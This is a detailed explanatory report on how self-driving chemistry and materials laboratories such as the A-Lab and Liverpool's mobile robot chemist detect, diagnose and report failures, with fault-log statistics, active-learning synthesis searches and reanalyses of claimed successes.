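# How self-driving chemistry and materials laboratories detect, correct and report their failures

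## What a self-driving laboratory is and how its experiments fail

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Research groups use these laboratories to look for battery electrolytes, catalysts and new inorganic materials. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) names three parts of a typical one: automated instruments, artificial intelligence that proposes experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the equipment and keeps the data. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) traces these laboratories back to DENDRAL, a 1960s program that predicted chemical structures from mass-spectrometry data, and to the laboratory robots of the 1980s. Recent systems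 work fast; in one campaign reviewed in *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a mobile robot ran 688 experiments on light-driven catalysts in eight days.

Laboratory work often goes wrong, whether people or machines do it. A technician who sees a tipped vial sets it upright and carries on, but a failure like that may stop an automated workflow, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Other failures don't stop the workflow, and the laboratory reports a false result. An evaluation of a self-driving laboratory therefore needs to establish how much it notices and repairs without people and whether the successes it reports are real.

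### The closed loop

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots, furnaces and an X-ray instrument to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported a 17-day campaign in which the A-Lab tried to make 57 compounds, called targets. Its work on one target, the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, shows how the loop works.

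Researchers first used a program to screen the Materials Project, a collection of computed crystal structures, for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, that should survive contact with air, and that had no entry in the main database of experimentally known structures. They then hand-picked targets whose starting powders were easy to get.

A machine-learning model then suggested up to five sets of starting powders by analogy with similar compounds, having learned which compounds resemble one another from some 33,000 published syntheses. A second model set the furnace temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small zirconia balls, transferred the slurry to a crucible, dried it and put it in a furnace for four hours. After the product cooled, the equipment ground it and spread it on a holder for an eight-minute X-ray scan.

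Software estimated from the scan how much of the powder was the target. In the A-Lab, more than half counts as a success. When the yield is lower, an active-learning algorithm (one that picks each new experiment based on earlier results) identifies which intermediate compounds formed and proposes starting powders that avoid the unhelpful ones. For the calcium iron phosphate, one route passed through two intermediates so stable that little energy remained to drive the last step. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, and the yield rose by about 70%.

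The A-Lab's loop was closed because X-ray results reached the program that chose the next recipe without a person relaying them. People still refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults. Wu and colleagues put the A-Lab at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where the fifth is full autonomy.

Coscientist and ChemCrow are language-model agents, in which a large language model plans the task and calls tools such as web search, code execution or laboratory hardware. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built Coscientist around GPT-4, which could search the internet, read equipment manuals, run Python and send code to a liquid-handling robot. People carried the sample plates between instruments. ChemCrow also runs on GPT-4. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry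 tools*, gave it 18 chemistry tools and a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis platform, which it used to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts. *AI for Science in Space* credits both agents with turning a scientist's intentions into equipment commands, but says their ability to handle physical faults needs separate proof.

### How a robot decides that it has made a compound

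The A-Lab assesses each powder using powder X-ray diffraction (XRD). The instrument directs X-rays at the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. Atoms in a crystal sit in regular layers, and at certain angles the X-rays scattered from successive layers reinforce one another and produce a peak. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. A crystalline compound therefore has a characteristic pattern, and a mixture produces the overlapping patterns of its components.

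Identification begins with matching a sample's pattern against reference patterns. In the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns picks out the compounds most likely to be present. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the software simulated them from the targets' computed structures.

A second program checks the answer by Rietveld refinement. It calculates the diffraction pattern that a mixture of the candidate compounds would give, then adjusts values such as the atomic spacing, the grain size and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The best-fitting amounts provide the estimate of how much of the target compound the powder contains. The remaining mismatch measures how badly the candidates account for the data.

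A small mismatch does not establish what a sample contains, because quite different mixtures can fit the same XRD pattern. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), who include members of the A-Lab's own group, explain in *Dara* that XRD is sensitive to how atoms are arranged but does not directly measure composition, so compounds with the same arrangement produce similar patterns. The strong peaks of one compound can also hide the weak peaks of another. Their program lists every combination that fits well and leaves the choice to experts or further measurements.

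For example, sodium chloride (table salt) and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium share the same positions at random, an arrangement called compositional disorder. Its X-ray diffraction (XRD) pattern closely resembles that of either pure salt, with the peaks slightly shifted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, add that elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally, so XRD may not show whether two such metals occupy separate positions or share them. They conclude that anyone reporting a new compound must check whether known compounds would explain the pattern equally well. They also judged automated Rietveld analysis not yet reliable.

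### Five kinds of failure

Some experiments fail because of hardware or communication faults. Wu and colleagues staged three hardware faults for their study of remote repair: an arm that halts halfway through moving a vial, a vial holder that is missing when the run should start, and a gripper that drops its vial. Communication faults can be harder to deal with. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a message to an instrument times out, the control script may be unable to determine whether the instrument carried out all, part or none of the command.

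Experiments sometimes fail because the instructions are wrong, even though the equipment works. Coscientist once used an incorrect name for a heater-shaker command, and procedures for ChemCrow's syntheses sometimes failed RoboRXN's checks because they specified too little solvent. These errors tend to surface early because the software rejects them. Code that runs without an error message but specifies the wrong procedure is harder to catch. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a checking system designed partly to catch such code.

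In a failed synthesis, the experiment runs as instructed but does not make the intended compound. The A-Lab never obtained a calcium chromium phosphate, CaCr₂P₂O₉, because the ammonium phosphate in the starting mixture evaporated on heating and left the remaining elements in the wrong proportions. Nothing had broken, and the result was accurate and somewhat useful because it is evidence against using that starting powder.

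A faulty measurement gives wrong information about what is in the sample. When Coscientist ordered a run of chromatography (a technique that separates the components of a liquid) from a remote commercial laboratory, an air bubble entered the instrument along with the sample. Yang and colleagues give an example that is harder to notice, in which an incubator's sensor calibration has lapsed, so the display shows the intended conditions while the real ones drift.

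A self-driving laboratory can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound measurement. The A-Lab reported making a lead tin antimony oxide in which each metal has its own positions in the crystal. Leeman and colleagues fitted the same X-ray pattern with two known substances, tin oxide and a disordered relative of the pigment Naples yellow. If they are right, the A-Lab's result is a false success, which is a result that the system reports as achieved but later analysis does not support.

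Sorting failures by cause matters because a program that learns from the results may receive the same low score for a blocked dispenser, a bad scan and a recipe that does not work. *AI for Science in Space* explains that the program can learn to avoid good conditions because a machine broke down while testing them, and that attributing every disappointing result to the hardware discards real findings.

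A fault of any of the five kinds can be either an exception or a silent error. An exception is a fault that the control software registers, such as a failed grip or a lost connection. A silent error is one that no sensor or program registers, so the run continues and yields a misleading result. A clogged dispenser can cause either, depending on whether the system checks the amount dispensed. Silent errors do more harm in a closed loop than at an ordinary bench because, as *AEGIS* notes, the corrupted data affect later versions of the model and therefore later experiments. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) lists drifting instruments and ageing reagents among the causes of unreliability in these loops, and both can happen without setting off an alarm.

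### Detection, diagnosis and correction

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis means finding the cause, and correction means fixing the problem. Existing systems show that a machine that can do one of these cannot always do the others.

When the A-Lab runs at night, its software detects faults, but a person has to diagnose them and often correct them. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (July 2026), a jammed rack or spilled sample halts the work and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert. The student then looks through the laboratory's cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem.

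A laboratory can also correct faults quite effectively without much diagnosis. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) automatically restarts an experimental campaign after an unexpected device fault, within set limits, unless the fault would recur, as with an impossible recipe or a programming error. Most of the unexpected faults are temporary, such as a lost device connection or a sensor timeout, and the software can clear them by reinitializing the platform without identifying the cause.

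Diagnosing a failure does not always lead to a correction. Szymanski and colleagues traced the failed synthesis of an ytterbium molybdenum oxide to an error in the calculations behind the Materials Project. The compound is probably unstable, so no change of recipe would have helped.

After a correction, a person or a system still has to check the experiment, because a robot can put a dropped vial back in its holder and clear the alarm even though half the powder is gone. *AI for Science in Space* therefore treats verification as a separate step that must cover the sample and the measurement conditions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly calls for evidence at every step that the action succeeded, whereas much automation reports only that the software issued the command.

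This record also matters for assessing AI risk. Physical work often fails, and an AI system that repairs its own mistakes helps an untrained person more than one that needs a skilled chemist to clear each fault. Bran and colleagues say that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts, and that human operators and chemists heavily review and control any automated chemical platform. Reliable machine repair would reduce the need for that human oversight.

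### What each kind of evidence can show

Fault logs count exceptions, and a good log can also show which station fails most. The A-Lab's exception rate, for example, averaged about 3.9% over a year and a half. Fault logs don't record silent errors, so a laboratory with few sensors may have a cleaner log than one with many while leaving more errors undetected.

Campaign records list a laboratory's attempts and their results, including failures, so readers can compare the number of successes with the total number of attempts. The records often give less detail about human labour. *AI for Science in Space* cites a campaign in which a two-armed robot tested 143 conditions for growing cells over 111 days. People prepared and loaded materials and took the images, so the 111 days are not a measure of how long the robot ran unattended. The review advises against treating a record that mentions no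 interventions as proof that there were none.

A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once. Coscientist, for example, corrected its faulty heater-shaker command after consulting the manual. But the builders choose which runs to present, and one repaired error is weak evidence of how often the repair would work.

Controlled tests can measure how often a system is right, because the experimenters plant the faults and know the correct answers. LIRA, a system that inspects a robot's work by camera, scored 97.5% on 200 cases set up by its developers. *AI for Science in Space* notes that this figure measures inspection and reasoning, not whether the robot then put the object right. *LabRobFail* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory faults, scores detection, location, classification and the planning of a correction separately. This is a clear improvement, but simulated spills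 don't test physical clean-up. Experimenters can also plant only the faults they have thought of, and these may be easier to spot than the faults that occur in a working laboratory.

Interviews with builders, and their papers about running the equipment, can describe chores that don't appear in any log. These accounts seldom include counts, and the builders have a stake in the system.

Independent re-analysis tests reported successes. Leeman and colleagues reviewed the 43 compounds that the A-Lab's team had originally claimed and concluded that none was new. Their review was part of a dispute that ended in a correction to the A-Lab paper. They digitised the published plots, which they acknowledge gave them poorer data than the originals. Because they reviewed only claimed successes, they could not have found a compound that the robots made and the software missed.

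## Fault logs from the A-Lab and other running laboratories

### The A-Lab's stations and software

In the A-Lab, described by Szymanski and colleagues, one station prepares the powders, a second heats them, and a third grinds and scans the products. Each station has its own robot arm, and the arm that serves the four box furnaces travels along a four-metre rail.

A program called AlabOS coordinates the A-Lab's work. It breaks each experiment into tasks, such as mixing powders, heating a batch or taking an X-ray scan (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, *AlabOS*, 2024). Its database covers 28 devices and 289 places where a sample can sit, and shows which task has reserved each of them. A few of the devices exist only in the software, including one that counts the clean sample holders for the X-ray instrument and alerts people when none remain. The A-Lab still runs on AlabOS, according to *The Precursor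 Genome* (2026), which used the laboratory to study how pairs of powders react.

A task must reserve equipment before using it. A heating task, for example, reserves a furnace and its eight places, then a robot arm to load the crucibles. It releases the arm during heating so that other tasks can use it, and requests it again when the samples are ready to come out.

### What happens after an exception

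If an arm fails to pick up a sample, the software registers an exception and the task that sent the command pauses. The other stations keep working because their tasks run as separate processes, so a furnace that is already hot keeps heating. But only one task can control a device at a time, so any other task that needs the arm presumably has to wait.

If the A-Lab's programmers expected a fault, the task contains a routine that either retries the step or sends an operator a notification listing possible responses. The operator does the physical work and selects a response, and the task continues accordingly. Fei and colleagues call such a fault a recoverable exception.

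When no routine catches an error, it is unrecoverable and the whole task fails. AlabOS notifies the operators, who remove or replace the affected samples, reset the equipment and restart the system so that it can finish the other samples.

Many of the exceptions called "recoverable" still needed a person. According to the supplement to the A-Lab paper, an exception in the middle of a task pauses the task until a user intervenes, and the "recovery programs" that resolve most exceptions give that user step-by-step instructions. Fei and colleagues list 32 handling routines for the A-Lab's tasks, all of which request user input. They also report that the A-Lab recovered from 76% of the exceptions during powder retrieval from crucibles and 75% of those during X-ray diffraction. These figures combine retries by the software with repairs by people, so they do not measure how often the A-Lab repaired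 itself.

Some newer systems restart automatically after a fault. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* restarts a campaign after most unexpected device faults. It identifies each fault by the type of exception and the device it came from, and ignores the error message because the volumes and times in it differ each time. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the software stops and waits for a person. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, also reports a demonstration of error recovery without user intervention.

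### How often the A-Lab's tasks failed

The supplement by Szymanski and colleagues covers 2,455 samples over a year and a half and gives an average exception rate of about 3.9%. It does not state the denominator, but it plots the rates by task, so the figure is probably a share of tasks. The share of samples affected would then be higher.

Mechanical faults, such as an arm failing to pick up or put down an object, made up 89% of the exceptions. The rest were communication faults, such as a failure to fetch data from the X-ray instrument. The A-Lab's arms move between positions its builders programmed in advance. Wu and colleagues point out that such arms depend on precise fixtures and on every object being in its expected place, which may help explain why mechanical faults dominate.

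About 0.5% of the samples, roughly a dozen, were lost because their crucibles broke. Each time, a person had to remove the sample and record its loss in the software before the task could continue with the remaining samples.

Exception rates generally fell as the laboratory processed more samples. Szymanski and colleagues credit a better understanding of how the equipment fails, which they built into the automated error handling. The rates could also have fallen partly because the software now clears certain faults before they register as exceptions.

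The AlabOS paper breaks the rates down by task. It covers about 3,500 samples, and its chart of samples per quarter runs from March 2023 to July 2024, so the two logs probably overlap.

| Task | Most samples per task | Number of tasks | Tasks with an exception | Tasks with an unrecoverable exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing powders | 16 | 333 | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| Heating in a box furnace | 8 | 403 | 4.96% | 4.22% |
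| Heating in a tube furnace | 4 | 27 | 22.22% | 7.41% |
| Heating by hand | 8 | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving the powder | 1 | 2,818 | 4.19% | 0.99% |
| X-ray diffraction | 1 | 2,658 | 4.74% | 1.20% |
| Final storage | 1 | 2,574 | 0.12% | 0.04% |

Multiplying the percentages by the number of tasks gives about 277 tasks with exceptions, or one in every 32. About 84 of these were unrecoverable. Powder retrieval and diffraction account for 244 of the 277, partly because the A-Lab performs these tasks separately for each sample and partly because they involve many small movements.

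Box-furnace heating had only 20 exceptions, but 17 were unrecoverable, as were all four exceptions during weighing and mixing. Fei and colleagues explain that these tasks had few handling routines, and that some of the faults came from worn-out hardware or communication problems that had not appeared in earlier testing. They expect fewer unrecoverable errors as they add routines.

The 22% rate for tube furnaces, which heat samples in a controlled gas, is based on six exceptions in 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Heating by hand had no exceptions because people carried the samples to furnaces outside the automated system and brought them back.

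The table also makes it possible to estimate how many samples get through the A-Lab without trouble. A typical sample goes through weighing and mixing, a box furnace, powder retrieval, diffraction and storage. The chance that it meets no exception is the product of the chances at each task:

0.9880 × 0.9504 × 0.9581 × 0.9526 × 0.9988 ≈ 0.86

About 86% of samples would therefore have no exceptions, and about 93% would have no unrecoverable ones.

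This calculation assumes that exceptions occur independently across tasks. Faults may cluster, however, for instance in a week when a gripper is wearing out. Most exceptions would then affect a smaller number of samples, and more than 86% of samples would finish without one. Up to 16 samples share a mixing task and up to eight share a box furnace, so a single dropped crucible counts as an exception for every sample in the batch, even if the others are unharmed.

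Whole batches may matter more than single samples to the people on call. If eight samples share one mixing task and one furnace and then go through the remaining tasks separately, the chance that all eight finish without an exception is about 45%. At these rates, the 353 experiments in the A-Lab's 17-day campaign would have produced about 32 exceptions in powder retrieval and diffraction alone, or nearly two a day. The true number may have been higher, since the campaign was relatively early and the rates fell later.

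### Routine upkeep

Much of the human work in the A-Lab is routine and unrelated to exceptions. Before a campaign, according to Szymanski and colleagues, people load the vials, crucibles, grinding balls and bottles that each hold 50 to 100 grams of powder. They can refill or replace the powders without stopping the workflow. They also wash the X-ray sample holders when the laboratory runs out of clean ones.

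The final task for each sample is also a request for human help, in which AlabOS prompts an operator to put the finished sample in a designated place. The A-Lab ran this task 2,574 times in the period that the table covers. These planned requests, none of which counts as a fault, outnumbered tasks with exceptions by about nine to one.

The A-Lab's group has since built a second laboratory, for air-sensitive materials, inside a sealed glovebox filled with nitrogen. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign of 352 samples there. Robots weigh, mix, heat and grind the materials, but a person seals every X-ray sample under plastic film before it goes to an instrument outside the box. The group considers full automation technically feasible but chose this arrangement for its cost, robustness and flexibility. To allow for repairs, it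 placed most of the equipment along the walls, where people can reach it through the glove ports, and put the robot arms and furnaces, which need less maintenance, in the middle.

### The Liverpool robot chemist

The University of Liverpool kept an earlier and in some ways fuller log. Its mobile robot, an arm on a wheeled base, ran the 688 catalyst experiments in eight days, driving between eight stations that stored, filled, capped, illuminated and analysed glass vials. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, logged every error in a database and used footage from eight cameras to understand those that happened when nobody was there.

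During 50 days of experiments in April and May 2019, the laboratory measured 3,180 samples and the robot spent 4.5% of its time in error, or about 54 hours. The equipment that dispenses liquids and crimps caps onto the vials accounted for 60% of the error time, and the mobile robot for 17%. Recording the time lost shows which faults disrupt the work most, and the A-Lab's published rates do not include it. But the time lost also depends on how quickly somebody responds, since a small fault at night may last until morning.

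The error rate fell from 1.5% of samples in May to about 0.5% in July. The group had improved the robot's positioning and software, and had told operators to check more strictly for faulty supplies such as misshapen vials, so some of the gain came from people removing bad glassware before the robot picked it up. At the system's full pace of about 100 samples a day, a 0.5% rate would still mean an error every two days. Andrew Cooper, one of the robot's builders, told Chemistry World that it had taken a year to get from several failures a day to running for several days, and that eliminating every failure was not realistic.

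Operators cleared many of the errors without coming to the laboratory. They checked the camera footage and restarted the workflow if they judged it safe to continue. This works when the equipment only needs a reset, but not when an object has to be moved, such as a vial that has fallen over. Wu and colleagues' remote-control system is meant for such cases. The operator watches through a camera on the robot's wrist and steers the arm with a 3D mouse. In a small trial, people tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled the gripper's tilt than when a single knob controlled every movement.

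Liverpool's rate of 0.5% per sample is hard to compare with the one in seven estimated for the A-Lab. The Liverpool robot handled vials of liquid, while the A-Lab has to mix powders, heat them and get the product out of the crucible. The A-Lab's figure may also include faults that a retry cleared, and Liverpool may not have logged such faults as errors.

### Measures of unattended operation

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, propose reporting a laboratory's operational lifetime, because error rates do not show how long it can run before somebody has to step in. They separate assisted from unassisted lifetimes, and demonstrated from theoretical ones. In one of their own systems, a reactor that uses tiny droplets, an ingredient degraded within two days and a person had to make a fresh supply, so the demonstrated unassisted lifetime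 was two days. With fresh supplies, the reactor could run for up to a month without stopping or cleaning, which was its assisted lifetime.

By these definitions, the A-Lab's 17 days of continuous operation are an assisted lifetime, because people kept it supplied and dealt with exceptions. Its log does not record the longest period without human intervention. Volk and Abolhasani also consider the average lifetime across trials more important than the longest, because one good run may not be typical.

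Liverpool's robot could work for several days between restockings. Its input stations held up to 39 racks of 16 vials, and the software texted the operator when vials, liquids or solids ran low. The Engineer's *Liverpool researchers build mobile robot scientist* reported that the robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours in its eight-day campaign. In the 50-day log, it was actively operating for 32.6% of the time and spent much of the rest idle or at its charger. The two figures cover different periods and probably use different definitions of work.

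Argonne National Laboratory has proposed a simple task for comparing laboratories, in which the equipment tries to match a target colour by mixing four dyes, photographing the result and using it to choose the next mixture. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023) measured how long an experiment could run without human input and how many commands the instruments completed in that time. Their best run lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes and included 387 commands. A separate robot refilled the dyes, so a person did not have to step in to do it.

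Each measure has a weakness. Ginsburg and colleagues acknowledge that the time a laboratory runs without humans depends on how long each step takes. A heating cycle in the glovebox laboratory takes 21 hours on average, so one furnace could exceed Argonne's record while doing very little work. Counting commands avoids this problem, but the count depends on how the programmers divide the work, and an Argonne command is not equivalent to an A-Lab task.

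The 387 commands are also hard to turn into a failure rate, because they come from the best run, which is weak evidence of how the equipment usually performs. If the run had not been selected as the best, that many successes in a row would suggest that fewer than about 1% of commands fail. However, the run ended because the system had mixed all 128 planned colours, so it might have gone on for longer.

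Ginsburg and colleagues at Argonne found that most of their failures occurred while instruments were receiving and processing commands, whereas mechanical faults dominated at the A-Lab. This may be because Argonne's robots moved standard plastic plates and pumped harmless dyes. The Argonne paper does not give counts by failure type, so the comparison is rough.

### What fault logs leave out

Published fault counts from 2025 and 2026 appear scarce, though newer papers describe in detail how laboratory software responds to faults. The existing logs share several gaps.

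The most important gap in these logs is silent errors. At the Liverpool laboratory, Burger and colleagues tested the capping equipment on 64 vials, all of which went on to gas analysis. One vial gave an off-scale oxygen reading and its cap turned easily by hand, so the group assumed that it had not sealed properly. The laboratory's software checked whether the robot had put an object down correctly but not whether it had gripped it. The builders had never seen a grip fail during operation and considered the check unnecessary. Without that check, the log could not record a failed grip directly.

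The Liverpool laboratory also checked for silent errors by including two control samples with a fixed recipe in every batch, so that a drift in the equipment would show up as a change in the controls' results. Over 82 measurements, those results had a standard deviation of about 9%.

The logs also contain little information about a sample's condition after a recovery. AlabOS can show that a task resumed and where the sample should now be, but not whether the sample is still usable.

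The A-Lab's table shows 2,818 powder retrievals but only 2,574 final storage tasks, a difference of 244 samples. Unrecoverable exceptions during retrieval and diffraction explain about 60 of these. The rest may be experiments that users cancelled or samples that were still waiting, but the table does not list these separately.

An exception rate gives every exception the same weight, whether an arm misses an empty vial or a furnace overheats. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that laboratories break down their results by task, device and type of fault, and report the worst cases, because an average can hide a rare but severe safety failure. It also recommends that reports of a laboratory's speed include the resources used by failed attempts and retries. The A-Lab's table breaks down exceptions by task, but it does not show how much time or material the laboratory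 lost on the 277 tasks with exceptions.

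## How the A-Lab responded when a synthesis failed

Szymanski and colleagues report that only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried in its 17-day campaign produced their targets, although some of the others were low-temperature trials meant to show where a reaction went wrong.

The corrected version of the A-Lab paper lists 36 of the 57 targets as made and 17 as not obtained. The other four are inconclusive because known compounds could also explain their X-ray patterns. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts the campaign as evidence of automated synthesis guided by X-ray results, but treats those four results as unresolved.

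### From published recipes to active learning

For MgNi(PO₃)₄, a magnesium nickel phosphate, the first of the A-Lab's five literature-based recipes used the most common starting powder for each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, the software searched its database for a similar compound that chemists had made from different powders. It found a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium powder with a nickel one. The other three recipes came from less similar compounds, the last of them an yttrium molybdenum oxide. The five recipes differed little; some, for example, used magnesium carbonate instead of the oxide, or a different ammonium phosphate.

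The A-Lab heated the samples from all five recipes at the average of the recipes' predicted temperatures, which was 900 °C in this case. One furnace could then heat the samples together, though the temperature might not suit every recipe.

If none of these recipes succeeds, the A-Lab switches to its active-learning algorithm, ARROWS3 (Autonomous Reaction Route Optimization with Solid-State Synthesis), which relies on two rules.

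One rule is that solids tend to react in pairs. Atoms move slowly through a solid, so reactions start where two grains touch, and a recipe with four ingredients usually proceeds as a series of reactions, each between two compounds. Once the A-Lab has recorded how a pair reacts, it can predict the same reaction in any recipe that contains the pair. The rule can fail if part of the mixture melts, because atoms then move freely and several compounds can react together.

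The other rule is to avoid intermediate compounds that leave little driving force, which is the drop in free energy when the materials in the crucible turn into the target. It is measured here in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. If the early reactions use up most of the available energy, the last step may need a long time or a very high temperature. ARROWS3 calculates the driving force from energies in the Materials Project, so any errors in those energies affect the result.

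ARROWS3 repeats a recipe 300 °C below the predicted temperature to identify which intermediates form. It then raises the temperature in 100 °C steps until the target makes up more than half of the powder or the temperature reaches the original prediction. The algorithm adds each reaction it identifies to a database shared by all the targets, which held 88 reactions by the end of the campaign. It uses these records to propose starting powders that should avoid the unhelpful reactions.

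The database also reduces the number of experiments needed. If a new recipe produces the same intermediates as one that has already failed, ARROWS3 does not test it at higher temperatures, on the assumption that it will end the same way. For the calcium titanium nickel phosphate CaTiNiP₂O₉, the available powders allowed 18 combinations at four temperatures, or 72 experiments. The algorithm could skip 24 of them because calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide, another of the available powders, below 700 °C. All the remaining combinations led to one of two sets of intermediates, and neither set reacted further. Szymanski and colleagues estimate that such shortcuts can remove up to 80% of the possible experiments.

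The database of pairwise reactions should become more useful as it grows. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) describes ARROWS3 and reports a test of it on a set of experiments with the superconductor YBCO. The algorithm tended to find the best routes more often when it had collected more pairwise reactions.

### A successful search and an exhausted one

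The A-Lab first tried four recipes for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ at 1,100 °C, according to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues. The samples were glassy and contained little of the target, probably because the mixtures had melted. The A-Lab repeated the recipes at 800 °C, and all four produced the same two intermediates, calcium phosphate and iron phosphate. The driving force for turning these into the target was only 8 meV per atom.

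ARROWS3 then proposed two new recipes. Each combined an iron oxide and an ammonium phosphate that the A-Lab had not yet tested together, so the database did not predict that iron phosphate would form. One recipe formed the same intermediates as before. The other gave X-ray peaks that matched no known compound, which was enough to mark it as a different route.

At 900 °C the second recipe produced CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which has a driving force of 77 meV per atom to react with calcium oxide and form the target. At 1,000 °C the powder was 75% target, above the A-Lab's 50% threshold, so the search ended after about 13 experiments.

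The winning recipe contained calcium oxide, the iron oxide Fe₃O₄ and diammonium phosphate. One of the failed recipes differed only in using monoammonium phosphate. ARROWS3 had not predicted that this change would lead to CaFe₃P₃O₁₃. It had ruled out the combinations it predicted would fail and selected two for which it had less data, one of which worked. Mineralogists have since described a natural mineral with the same composition as the target, which supports the prediction that the compound can exist but does not confirm what the A-Lab made.

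The search for BaGdCrFeO₆, an oxide of barium, gadolinium, chromium and iron, began in much the same way. At 1,000 °C, four recipes gave mixtures of barium chromate and gadolinium chromium oxide instead of the target. At 700 °C, two of them had already formed barium chromate, while the other two had hardly reacted. ARROWS3 proposed barium hydroxide as a new source of barium because its database had no record yet of the compound forming barium chromate, but it formed barium chromate as well.

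After finding two routes, the algorithm tested one recipe from each at 800 °C. The products resembled those from 1,000 °C, so it skipped 900 °C and stopped after 11 experiments.

Stopping the attempts to make BaGdCrFeO₆ was probably the right decision. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the calculations behind the Materials Project overstate the compound's stability, in which case no recipe may work. But ARROWS3 stops whenever it runs out of distinct routes, whether a compound needs different ingredients or cannot form at all, so people had to work out which explanation was more likely.

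### How many failed targets the algorithm recovered

Of the 36 targets counted as made, 30 came from the literature-based recipes and six from active learning. Leaving aside the four inconclusive compounds, the literature-based recipes succeeded for 30 of 53 targets (57%). ARROWS3, the active-learning algorithm, then succeeded for six of the remaining 23 (26%), which were the harder cases.

The four inconclusive compounds make the recovery rate somewhat uncertain. If all four had failed in the first stage, the rate would range from 22% (if ARROWS3 made none of them) to 37% (if it made them all).

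The repair rate also depends on what counts as a failure. ARROWS3 improved the yield of nine targets, only six of which had zero yield from the first recipes. CaFe₂P₂O₉ may be one of the other three, because the supplement describes its first yields as low, not zero. If these three also count as repaired failures, the rate is at most 9 of 26, or 35%.

These figures do not measure how much the two rules contributed, because the A-Lab did not try the same number of extra recipes chosen at random for comparison, and some of those might also have worked. The example of CaFe₂P₂O₉, in which one of two untested combinations succeeded, suggests that both the rules and some luck contributed.

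### Why 17 targets remained out of reach

Szymanski and colleagues give four causes for the remaining failures. The most common, affecting 11 targets, was slow reactions. In each case the last step had a driving force of about 50 meV per atom or less. Chemists usually respond by heating the powder longer or at a higher temperature, mixing it better, or grinding the product and heating it again. ARROWS3 could do none of these. It never went above the temperature predicted from the literature, every sample spent four hours at its highest temperature, and the workflow had no way to return a heated product for another round. The starting powders were also limited to simple, air-stable compounds.

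The second cause was evaporation, which prevented the synthesis of the calcium chromium phosphate CaCr₂P₂O₉. The researchers measured the elements in one sample with an electron microscope and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture. With enough recorded reactions, ARROWS3 could in principle learn to avoid this loss by favouring combinations of ingredients that trap the phosphate in a solid before it can escape. Manganese oxides and ammonium phosphates, for example, react this way below 500 °C.

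One target, the molybdenum phosphate Mo(PO₃)₅, formed a glass instead of a crystal, even when heated to only 500 °C and cooled slowly. The researchers calculated that the glass can have an energy only 61 meV per atom above that of the crystal, so there is little to drive crystallisation. A glass also has no sharp X-ray peaks, so ARROWS3 gets little information about what happened.

Errors in the calculated energies probably explain three more failures: BaGdCrFeO₆, the ytterbium molybdenum oxide described earlier and the lanthanum manganese oxide La₅Mn₅O₁₆. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃, a well-known compound that is highly unstable according to the calculations. If the calculated energy of LaMnO₃ were corrected, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer appear stable.

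The failure of the remaining target, the tantalum lead oxide Ta₄PbO₁₁, falls outside the four causes. It was expected, because calculations had predicted that the compound would be less stable than competing phases.

Among the causes of the 17 failures, only phosphate evaporation looks like a problem ARROWS3 could have solved with the choices available to it. Most of the other failures required a change to the laboratory's procedures or to the calculations that selected the target.

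### Repairs by hand

After the campaign, researchers tried again to make the 11 targets whose reactions had been too slow. They repeated six of the syntheses at higher temperatures. For the other five, they ground the A-Lab's product in a mortar, mixed it with ethanol and zirconia balls, dried it and heated it again. Two of the 11 attempts worked.

| Target | Driving force (meV per atom) | Original temperature | Change made by people | Result |
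|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂ | 12 | 1,000 °C | Heated to 1,100 °C | Pure target |
| CuAg₂P₂O₇ | 43 | 900 °C | Heated to 1,000 °C | No obvious change |
| V₃AgO₈ | 33 | 800 °C | Heated to 1,000 °C | No obvious change |
| KMg₃V₃CuO₁₂ | 7 | 900 °C | Heated to 1,100 °C | No obvious change |
| Na₃V₃Cr₂O₁₂ | 8 | 800 °C | Heated to 1,000 °C | No obvious change |
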